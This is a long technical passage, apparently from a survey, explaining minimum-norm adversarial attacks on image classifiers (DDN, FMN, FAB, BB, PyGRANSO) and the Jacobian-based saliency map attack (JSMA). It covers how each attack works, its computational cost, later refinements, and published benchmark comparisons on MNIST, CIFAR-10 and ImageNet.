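The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2018, does not search for c. It keeps a size limit ε and takes one normalised gradient step at a time. It shrinks ε by a small percentage if the image is adversarial and increases ε if not, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. The search crosses back and forth over the decision boundary while its direction improves, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Rony and colleagues report L2 distances comparable to the best at the time in far fewer iterations. Their methods also came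 first for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition where entrants had no access to the target's gradients.

Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extend the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Each step of their attack, FMN, works as follows:

1. Compute the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, and the gradient g of that gap.
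2. Set the limit. Before the first success, ε is the current size of the change plus gap/‖g‖\*, the linear estimate of the distance still to go. After that, ε becomes ε(1 − γ) if the current image is adversarial and ε(1 + γ) if it is not. When ε shrinks, it is also capped at the size of the smallest adversarial change so far.
3. Move δ by α against g/‖g‖₂, project it onto the limit and clip the pixels.

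Both γ and α shrink as the run goes on, which damps the oscillation.

The curved example shows why FMN can find a smaller perturbation than DeepFool. With α = 1 and γ = 0.05, FMN's first limit is 0.36, and its first step ends at the same point as DeepFool's. The second limit, 0.454, already gives an adversarial image with a smaller change than DeepFool's final 0.459. No adversarial perturbation is as small as the third limit, 0.431, so FMN raises the limit to 0.453. By then the perturbation has turned further towards the best direction, and the image is adversarial again.

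FMN also differs from DDN in that it needs no starting value for ε and uses the difference of logits instead of cross-entropy. If a change is already shorter than the limit, FMN leaves it alone, whereas DDN stretches it. Pintor and colleagues say this stretching hampers the search under other norms, especially sparse ones.

### Following the decision boundary

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, also build on DeepFool's linear approximation. Their attack, FAB, uses gradients and is not a version of the Boundary Attack, despite its name. At each step, it approximates the boundary by a flat surface and projects onto the part of that surface inside the box, a constraint that DeepFool's published algorithm doesn't enforce. This projection is easy to compute for L1, L2 and L-infinity. FAB then steps slightly past the surface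 to land on the adversarial side, and repeats the procedure, moving along the boundary towards the original image. Like DeepFool, it needs gradients for every class, so it becomes slow when there are many classes.

The Brendel and Bethge gradient attack (BB), from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), borrows from the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which can be very different from the original. A binary search between the two images then finds a point near the boundary in ten forward passes. At each later step, BB uses the gradient to estimate the local direction of the boundary. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that brings it closest to the original while staying on the estimated boundary, keeping pixel values in the allowed range and remaining within a set distance of the current point. The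 argument for starting far away is that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, while they may be close to zero around the original image.

### How the attacks compared in 2021

Pintor and colleagues ran five of these attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, with at least 1,000 forward passes per run. The table gives their untargeted L2 results, with median distances, for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. "Passes to converge" is the number of forward passes an attack needed to come within 10% of its final distance.

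| Attack | Distance, settings tuned per image | Distance, same settings for all images | Passes to converge | Milliseconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 67 | 25.9 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 18 | 84.3 |
| BB | 0.63 | 0.86 | 22 | 26.6 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 13 | 24.1 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 28 | 24.9 |

With per-image tuning, the distances differ by about 10%, but this takes a lot of computation because each value in that column is the best of roughly 10 to 16 runs. With one setting for all images, DDN and FMN do almost as well, while BB and Carlini and Wagner's attack do much worse. The convergence scores can be misleading, since an attack that quickly settles on a poor answer scores well.

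Under L-infinity, the tuned medians on the same network were 0.032 for FMN and BB and 0.033 for FAB. FMN's advantage here was speed, at 25 milliseconds per pass compared with 61 for BB and 85 for FAB.

The differences were much larger on some digit networks. On one trained for robustness, the tuned L2 medians were 0.79 for DDN, 0.94 for FMN, 1.61 for BB and 2.97 for FAB. Using FAB alone would have made the network look almost four times as robust as DDN showed it to be. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images are the cause. On another robust digit network, Carlini and Wagner's attack returned a median of 4.22, compared with 1.23 for FMN. It ran with 9 values of c and at most 250 iterations for each, a small fraction of its original budget, so the result is better evidence of its efficiency than of what it can eventually find.

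FMN also did well at PGD's task of fooling a network within a fixed limit. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L2 limit of 0.15 and 1,000 queries for each attack, it fooled a ResNet18 network on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD. Under L-infinity, the figures were 55.2% and 51.0% for ResNet18, but both attacks scored 49.0% on a VGG network. A single minimum-norm run also gives the success rate at every other limit.

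### A general-purpose solver

All these attacks depend on projections or formulas that exist only for a few distances. Liang and colleagues instead adapted PyGRANSO, a solver for general constrained problems that accepts functions with kinks. At each iteration, the solver builds a simplified local model of the objective and constraints, solves that model to find a direction, and tries different step lengths along it.

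The box constraint is difficult for such a solver because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 features, each with an upper and a lower limit. Constraint folding replaces all these limits with a single constraint. It measures how far each feature is outside its range, counting zero if it is inside, and requires the L2 norm of these excesses to be zero. Folding also handles the L-infinity problem on which Carlini and Wagner's simple objective failed. The solver minimises a separate variable s and requires every pixel's change to be at most s, so all the pixels whose changes exceed s affect the search together.

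PyGRANSO's main advantage over PGD and FAB is its stopping test. PGD and FAB stop after a preset number of steps, whether or not they have finished. PyGRANSO stops when the constraints hold and no small move seems to help, both within a tolerance, and otherwise reports how far off it is. Passing this test doesn't prove that the solution is the global optimum. PyGRANSO also accepts almost any distance with a gradient, including a perceptual distance that compares images by another network's internal responses to them.

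PyGRANSO with folding found distances hardly smaller than FAB's. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, its mean L2 distance was 1.00, compared with 1.02 for FAB. Under L-infinity, both means were 0.0298. PyGRANSO with folding was usually faster than FAB on the minimum-norm form, but about ten times slower than APGD on the maximum-loss form.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the solver's results were consistent, using the L1.5 distance on 60 images. They estimated the smallest perturbation for each image, then ran the maximum-loss form with a limit of 1.2 times that size. Every image had a known adversarial perturbation within its limit, but 13% kept their correct label. With a limit of 0.8 times the estimate, the solver fooled the network on about 2% of the images, so its estimates for those images had been too high.

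### Combining attacks in 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) converts APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min. The attack sets its first limit on the perturbation's size with the same linear estimate as FMN. The limit then shrinks after each success and grows after each failure, and the step size changes in proportion. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. One run therefore replaces a series of APGD runs at different limits.

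They also combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. A greedy procedure divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improves the result most per added pass. They chose the allocation on 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others.

Under L2, at the usual fixed limits, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 passes. With 12,000, it left an average of 1.5 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack did. Whether the combination saves computation depends on the network. On one CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack used 7,006 passes and left 71.1% of images correctly classified, while the combination used 4,000 and left 70.5%. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack used 2,204 passes and left 20.3%, while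 the combination used 4,000 and left 16.8%.

AutoAttack remained slightly ahead under L-infinity. With 12,000 passes, the combination matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 networks and was 0.2 points worse on average.

These comparisons test the combination of attacks, not APGD_min alone, but the allocation gives some idea of what each attack contributes. When the budget was 12,000 passes, APGD_min received 7,500 of them under L-infinity and 2,900 under L2. FMN received 1,000 under L-infinity and none under L2, and DDN, which was available for L2, also received none. Most of the L2 budget went to a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on the label constraint as it runs, and to the augmented Lagrangian attack that Rony, Granger and colleagues published in 2020.

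## How does JSMA choose which inputs to change?

JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas most of the attacks in the previous section spread small changes over many pixels. Papernot and colleagues start from the minimum-norm problem with a target class t and the L0 distance, which counts the changed pixels. Gradient descent can't minimise this distance directly, because each pixel's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the pixel changes. JSMA therefore searches greedily. At each step, it uses derivatives to pick the two pixels that look most useful, changes both, and recomputes the derivatives.

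### The Jacobian and the saliency map

Each entry of the Jacobian, ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, is the slope of class j's logit with respect to pixel i. Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative because they compute it starting at the input. They differentiate the first layer with respect to the pixels, then use the chain rule to get each later layer's derivatives from those of the layer before. The Jacobian gives separate derivatives for each class, whereas the other gradient attacks usually differentiate a single number, such as a loss.

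"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" illustrates how JSMA chooses inputs with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large around this jump and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can see which inputs are worth changing.

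The saliency map reduces the ten derivatives for each pixel to one score. Let

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of brightening pixel i on the target's logit, and
bᵢ = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t, its summed effect on the other logits.

The score for increasing a pixel is then

Sᵢ = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and Sᵢ = aᵢ·|bᵢ| otherwise.

The first condition rejects pixels that would lower the target's logit, and the second rejects pixels that would raise the other logits overall. The product gives higher scores to pixels that both raise the target's logit and lower the others substantially. A pixel with a = 5 and b = −5 scores 25, while one with a = 9.5 and b = −0.5 scores 4.75, although the magnitudes of a and b add up to 10 in both cases.

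For decreasing a pixel, the signs are reversed:

Sᵢ = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0, and Sᵢ = |aᵢ|·bᵢ otherwise.

A pixel now qualifies if darkening it raises the target's logit and lowers the others overall.

### Why JSMA scores pairs

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds up the two pixels' effects on the target to get α and their effects on the other classes to get β. It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel makes up for the other's flaw:

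| Change | Effect on target | Summed effect on other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel alone | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other classes rise |
| Second pixel alone | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target falls |
| Both pixels | α = 4.5 | β = −5.9 | 26.55 |

The example also shows how strict the single-pixel rule is. With ten classes, the first pixel alone raises the target by 4.99 relative to the average of the other nine, and adding the second increases this only to 5.16. The second pixel would be far more useful if its whole effect of −6 fell on the target's closest rival, but β would be the same because it is the sum of the effects on the other classes.

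Larger groups of pixels would qualify even more often, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A digit image already has 306,936 pairs.

### The loop

The attacker sets θ, the change made to each chosen pixel, and Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that may change. The attack then works as follows:

1. Put every pixel in the search set.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Score every pair in the search set and pick the best one.
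4. Change both pixels by θ.
5. Remove either pixel from the search set if it has reached 0 or 1.
6. Stop if the label is now t, if the search set is empty, or if the attack has reached its maximum number of steps. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

For a 784-pixel image, the maximum number of steps is 784·Υ/200, rounded down. The main experiment used a limit of 14.5%, which allows 56 steps and therefore changes to at most 112 pixels.

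It also used θ = +1, so every chosen pixel went straight to full brightness and left the search set. Papernot and colleagues found that smaller values of θ changed more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested this on an untargeted variant that can brighten or darken pixels. When they reduced the step from 1 to 0.1 on MNIST and limited each pixel's total change to 0.5, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

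### Logits or probabilities?

The JSMA paper's general description defines the saliency map using the network's output probabilities, but the implementation uses derivatives of the logits, which come from the last hidden layer and its one neuron per class. Papernot and colleagues explain that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the map less accurate, and they report better results with the logits.

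The choice between probabilities and logits also changes what the map measures. Probabilities add up to 1, so any rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others, and bᵢ = −aᵢ. The two conditions become one and the score becomes aᵢ². The best pair is then the two pixels that raise the target's probability fastest, so there is no need to search over pairs. Logits have no fixed sum, so one condition can hold without the other, as in the example above.

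Two later tests do not support the claim that logits work better in general. The table gives the average number of features changed when the attacker picks the easiest target class for each image. Every attack in the table succeeded on 100% of images.

| Test | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | 20 | 17 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, MNIST | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 25 |
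| Wiyatno and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

JSMA did better with probabilities than with logits in both MNIST tests. The two results for probabilities are nearly the same, but those for logits differ by a factor of 2.6, which suggests that the implementations differed. On CIFAR-10, each version did better in one of the two tests.

The logit version has a more basic weakness because it counts all rival classes equally. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) shows this using the derivative of the target's log-probability, which is the cross-entropy gradient given earlier with its sign reversed. In that derivative, each rival's logit is weighted by the rival's probability. In the paper's example, the first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the rest have zero, and the target is the second class. Only the first class is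 more probable than the target, yet JSMA gives as much credit for lowering the logit of a class whose probability is already zero as for lowering the first class's.

A step can even reduce the target's probability. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 1 and the first class's by 3, and lowers the third class's by 4. Then a = 1 and b = −1, so the pixel qualifies. But the average change in the logits, weighted by probability, is 0.5·3 + 0.49·1 − 0.01·4 = 1.95. The target's log-probability changes at a rate equal to the change in its own logit minus this average, or 1 − 1.95 = −0.95. JSMA can also reject a pixel that would help. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 but is rejected because it raises the least likely class's logit by 15, although that class has almost no chance of being predicted. As a remedy, Combey and colleagues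 weight each rival class's derivative by that class's probability.

### What the greedy search gives up

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". Once JSMA has pushed a pixel to its limit, the pixel stays there, even if later changes to other pixels make that change unnecessary.

An invented example with two classes and four pixels, all starting at 0, shows the cost. Let the target's lead over its rival be

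lead = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₂x₃ + 0.1x₄ − 5.5,

with half of every change coming from the target's logit and half from the rival's. At the start, the slopes are 3, 2, 2 and 0.1. JSMA brightens the first pixel and, say, the second, which brings the lead to −0.5. It then has to brighten the remaining two, so it changes all four pixels. Brightening only the second and third would have given a lead of +0.5, but their joint effect doesn't appear in the slopes at the start, and JSMA cannot undo its first choice.

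JSMA also doesn't account for how far each pixel can still move. Brightening a pixel with a slope of 5 and a value of 0.9 can add at most 0.5 to the lead, while brightening one with a slope of 3 and a value of 0 can add 3. JSMA still picks the first. It can therefore miss the smallest L0 change even for a linear classifier, where ranking pixels by weight times the distance they can move would find that change exactly.

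JSMA does not check whether a step has brought the input closer to the target. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also uses gradients to pick candidate pixels, but it accepts a swap only if the true loss does not get worse.

These shortcuts make JSMA change far more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freezing those that contribute least. On MNIST with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA with logits and 45 with probabilities. Their method is also greedy, so the true minimum could be even lower. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that JSMA "makes no claims of optimality".

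### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. The network classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine, with no limit on the number of pixels they could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, with between 2 and 108 pixels changed.

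The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for 270,000 attempts. With the 14.5% limit, 97.10% succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. The success rate was almost the same for all three sets, and higher limits barely improved it.

Carlini and Wagner report a much higher average of 56 pixels for the same logit version. They set no limit, so their average includes difficult cases that Papernot and colleagues would have counted as failures. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if each of the failed 2.9% had needed all 784 pixels, the original average would have risen only to about 53. Some of the gap must come from the network or the implementation.

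Darkening pixels worked less well. Of 9,000 attempts, 64.7% succeeded, changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. This lower average covers only the successful attempts, so it doesn't show that darkening is more efficient. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels removes information the network needs to recognise the target. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there is little to darken. But darkening is not always worse. When Wiyatno and Xu used probabilities, set no limit and chose the easiest target for each image, it always succeeded on MNIST and needed 16.9 pixels, compared with 17.9 for brightening.

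Papernot and colleagues also ran the brightening attack on a completely black image. The results for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits, which the team took as evidence that the map finds features relevant to each class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attacks and got no recognisable digits, so the network can evidently assign the label without one.

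### Which digits are hard to change?

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As target classes, 1 and 7 were hard to reach and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Pairs of classes that needed more changed pixels also had lower success rates, as expected with a fixed limit on the number of changes.

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that, for the difficult pairs, JSMA needed more pixels to leave the original class but roughly the usual number to get from there to the target. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some classes. The direction of the change probably also matters, because this version of JSMA can only add ink, and a 1 has less ink than an 8. Carlini and Wagner's network classified an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8, which fits this explanation.

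To compare class pairs without relying on a single limit, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack at nine limits on the share of pixels changed, from 0.3% to 38.3%. For each pair, they plotted the average share of pixels changed against the success rate and used the area under the curve as the pair's "hardness".

Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict hardness without running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of pixel pairs that score zero in the first saliency map, so a value near 1 means that JSMA has few useful pairs to choose from. Averaged over 1,000 images, it showed a pattern similar to the measured hardness. But it doesn't depend on how large the nonzero scores are, so an image with a single useful pair has a distance close to 1 even if changing that pair is enough to change the label. This makes it risky to measure a network's robustness by the smallest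 adversarial distance over a dataset, as they propose.

### Can people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. The study had three parts, with 74, 184 and 203 participants. These add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

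| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | not stated | 71% |

Papernot and colleagues treat changing 14.29% of an image's pixels as a threshold for human perception. That is 112 of 784 pixels, the most that JSMA can change under its 14.5% limit. They grouped the images into five bands, the last of which runs from 14.29% to 100%. The study therefore shows that people can usually read digits altered within the attack's limit, but it doesn't show how many pixels must change before recognition starts to fail.

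The study with human participants also does not support the JSMA paper's claim that people cannot perceive the changes, because participants were not asked whether a picture looked altered. Carlini and Wagner describe the results of their L0 attack as visually noticeable, although it changes far fewer pixels than JSMA.

The third part of the study varied θ. When θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, people named the digits about as accurately as in unaltered images. At −1 and +1, accuracy fell to 90.5% and 90%. The setting that changes the fewest pixels therefore makes the digits slightly harder for people to recognise.

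Later work casts doubt on using a pixel count as a proxy for human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of the usual pixel distances, including L0, matched human perception. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a test in which 40 people viewed MNIST images with L0-limited changes meant to make them see a different digit. When they did see a different digit, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations tended to agree with them less often than ordinary networks did.

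## What does JSMA cost, and what has replaced it?

JSMA needs very few passes through the network. Most of its computation goes into searching for the best pair of pixels, and this work grows with the square of the number of features. Later attacks drop that search and change fewer pixels.

### The cost of one step

For each pixel, the pair score needs its effect on the target's logit and its summed effect on the other logits. Two backward passes are enough to compute both for every pixel. The first computes the gradient of the target's logit, and the second computes the gradient of the sum of all the logits. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives the summed effect on the other logits. The full Jacobian would take one backward pass per class, so ten for a digit network. The forward method that Papernot and colleagues use keeps 784 derivatives for every neuron, one per input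 pixel.

A step also needs one forward pass. The average successful attack in their main experiment changed 32 pixels in 16 steps, which takes 32 backward passes and 17 forward passes, including one to check the final label. An attack that runs to the limit of 56 steps takes 112 backward passes and 57 forward passes. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they are far below the thousands of passes that many other white-box attacks use.

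The pair search is a different matter:

| Input | Features | Pairs at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 picture, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| Photograph, 299 × 299 in colour | 268,203 | about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Carlini and Wagner estimate the work for the photograph at 2³⁶ per step, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, which counts each pair in both orders. A program that scored each pair only once, at a billion pairs per second, would need 36 seconds per step.

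The attacker can avoid most of this work, though. If two other pixels each raise the target's logit more than pixel p does and lower the other logits more, p cannot belong to the best pair, because replacing p with one of them would raise the score of any valid pair containing p. Sorting the pixels finds all such pixels quickly, so the attacker can discard them before the search begins. The version of JSMA that uses probabilities avoids the pair search.

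### The same attack with scores only

An attacker who sees only scores has to measure the slopes, which takes 785 queries per step on MNIST. Sixteen steps take 12,560 queries, or slightly fewer because finished pixels leave the search set. On a 299-by-299 colour photograph, a single step takes 268,204. These figures are calculated rather than measured. With the same number of queries, the attacker can get better information by setting each pixel in turn to full brightness instead of nudging it, because this measures the actual effect of the change JSMA will make to the pixels it chooses.

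Testing fewer pixels reduces the work an attack has to do. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) start with an attack that needs only the label and makes a large change to a randomly chosen pixel. On low-resolution images, a few tries are often enough, while high-resolution images need about 50 random pixels. But the new values can fall outside the valid range, so some of this success may come from violating the box constraint.

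Their second attack avoids this with a greedy local search. In each round, it tries changes in a small neighbourhood of pixels and uses the effect on the correct class's probability to decide what to change. A round that tests 100 pixels takes about 100 queries instead of 785. The attacker needs only the correct class's probability and the ranking of the top classes, not the full list of scores. On ImageNet, the search changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average. It can also meet the stricter goal of pushing the correct class out of the top k predictions.

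*ZOO* (Chen, 2017) also estimates gradients from confidence scores, using coordinate descent. This updates a few features at a time, so the attacker can start changing the image before estimating the whole gradient. Importance sampling directs queries to the features that seem most useful. Dimension reduction shrinks the search space. A change defined on a 32-by-32 colour grid and then enlarged to fit the photograph has 3,072 variables instead of 268,203. The hierarchical version starts with a coarse grid and refines it. However, the enlarged change covers whole blocks of pixels, so dimension reduction is of little use to an attacker who wants to change only a few pixels.

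Sparse-RS, a score-based attack from 2022, uses no slopes. It fixes the number of features it may change and tries random alterations within that limit. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) tested it with up to 2,000 queries per image. On one MNIST network trained to resist other kinds of attack, it fooled the network on 98.9% of images by changing at most 24 pixels, using an average of 240 queries. That is about a fiftieth of the number needed with finite differences, although this attack was untargeted, which is easier than JSMA's task. Results on harder networks were much weaker. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks, with the same limit of 24 features, it succeeded on 31% of images and used an average of 1,470 queries.

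JSMA can also run on a substitute model as part of a transfer attack. Combey and colleagues tried this with ten untargeted JSMA variants on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes. They made each attack change a fixed share of the features instead of stopping when the substitute's label changed, because an image just past the substitute's boundary often doesn't fool the target model. With 1% of features changed, 32% to 50% of the images fooled the target, depending on the variant. With 5% changed, the range was 68% to 78%.

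### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own L0 attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of features changed.

| Images and target class | Carlini and Wagner | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
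| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on all the images, except JSMA with logits, which succeeded on 98% for the hardest MNIST targets. JSMA falls further behind as the target gets harder. On MNIST, the logit version changed 2.4 times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack for the easiest target and 5.5 times as many for the hardest. JSMA's search cannot backtrack, so a longer attack gives it more chances to make a poor choice.

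On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner recorded a success rate of 0% for both versions of JSMA. Their own attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. The photographs have 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so 410 pixels is about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels on MNIST.

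This need not contradict Papernot and colleagues, who wrote that they had "no reason to believe" their method would do badly on larger architectures. Extra layers make each pass slower, but the number of pairs depends on the size of the input. JSMA also reached every target on CIFAR-10, a harder task than MNIST, although it changed many features to do so.

The 0% success rate is weak evidence about what JSMA could achieve on photographs. Carlini and Wagner counted the attack as failing because the pair search required too much computation to run. They say success "falls off dramatically" when JSMA scores single pixels, but they give no figures. Their explanation also doesn't account for the result of the probability version, which needs no pair search.

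### Shrinking the set of pixels

JSMA adds pixels to the set it changes, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack removes them from the set it is allowed to change:

1. Run their L2 attack, changing only the allowed pixels, to get an adversarial change δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the objective f at the altered image.
3. Find the pixel with the smallest contribution, measured by the size of gᵢδᵢ, and freeze it at its original value.
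4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial image.

The product takes account of both the size of a change and its usefulness. A pixel that moved by 0.5 where the slope is 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one that moved by 0.1 where the slope is 2 contributes 0.2, so the attack freezes the first. Choosing by the size of the change alone gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large. (The printed rule picks the smallest signed product. Taken literally, it would freeze the most useful pixel, because a useful change makes the product negative.)

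The four-pixel example from the previous section shows the benefit of working in this direction. There the target's lead was

lead = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₂x₃ + 0.1x₄ − 5.5,

and JSMA changed all four pixels because it brightened the first one too early. The smallest L2 change that closes the gap is about (0.61, 0.68, 0.68, 0.02), and the four contributions are 1.8, 2.3, 2.3 and 0.002. Carlini and Wagner's attack would freeze the fourth pixel, then the first. Raising the remaining two to 0.94 is enough, and neither can do it alone, so the attack stops at the true minimum of two pixels. It finds this answer because it measures the slopes at an altered image, where the second and third pixels already reinforce each other. In general, though, Carlini and Wagner claim only that the final set is minimal, not that it is the smallest possible.

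Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack also takes a lot of computation. If each round freezes one pixel, going from 784 allowed pixels to 16 takes 768 rounds. Carlini and Wagner reduce the work in each round by starting from the previous solution, which usually needs little adjustment. They begin with a very small c and double it until the L2 attack succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they had made the standard JSMA code 50 times faster. They avoid exact timings because they had written parallel code for only some of the attacks. Combey and colleagues found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where attacking one image with each of its nine possible targets took about an hour and a half with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 100 seconds with improved versions of JSMA.

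### Repairing the saliency map

Wiyatno and Xu removed two choices that JSMA leaves to the attacker, the target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Their non-targeted version lowers the correct class's score instead of raising a target's, which only requires swapping the sign conditions in the saliency map. At each step, Maximal JSMA scores every pixel pair for every class in both directions, makes the highest-scoring change, and records it so that later steps don't reverse it. For ten classes, this multiplies the number of pair scores by at least ten, but one run replaces nine targeted runs.

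The table gives the average number of features each attack changed on one set of networks, with success rates of at least 99.9%. The first two attacks only brighten pixels.

| Attack | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest of nine targets | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
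| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

Maximal JSMA did best on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where having more choices at each step led to worse results overall. The non-targeted version made a large difference when the attack used logits, probably because the ordinary score treats the correct class as just one of nine non-target classes, while the non-targeted score directly measures the fall in the correct class's logit.

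Wiyatno and Xu also give a reason to keep the logit version. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to block attacks, makes a network's logits so large that the gradients of its probabilities round to zero. On an MNIST network trained this way, JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of images using probabilities and on 100% using logits, where it changed an average of 37.1 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported that both versions fail, and attributed the logit version's failure to the larger logits. But multiplying every logit by the same number multiplies every pair score by that number's square and leaves the ranking unchanged, so larger logits alone cannot explain the failure.

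Combey and colleagues correct the score itself. Weighted JSMA uses their probability weighting, so the summed effect on the other classes becomes

bᵢ = Σ Fⱼ·∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t.

The conditions aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0 now guarantee that a small step raises the target's probability. The pixel that JSMA wrongly accepted in the previous section has a weighted sum of 0.5·3 − 0.01·4 = 1.46. Weighted JSMA rejects it because this sum is positive.

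Taylor JSMA also multiplies aᵢ and bᵢ by 1 − xᵢ, the distance the pixel can still move. In the earlier example, the nearly white pixel with a slope of 5 now scores below the black one with a slope of 3.

The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded on test images and the average number of features changed in the successful attacks. On both datasets, an attack could change at most about 112 features.

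| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3%, 44.6 features | 84.9%, 46.1 features |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0%, 38.1 features | 95.0%, 38.8 features |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7%, 35.5 features | 97.0%, 37.5 features |

The averages understate the improvement, because those for the new attacks include difficult cases on which JSMA failed. The success rates depend heavily on the network. Combey and colleagues also tried a second MNIST network, about as accurate as the one Papernot and colleagues used. On that network, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and the new attacks in more than 99.5%, so the advantage shrank from about 11 percentage points to 3. Combey and colleagues say they chose the first network partly because it showed their attacks to better effect. For their targeted tests, they also give no separate figures for JSMA with probabilities, which already ranks pixels by how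 fast they raise the target's probability.

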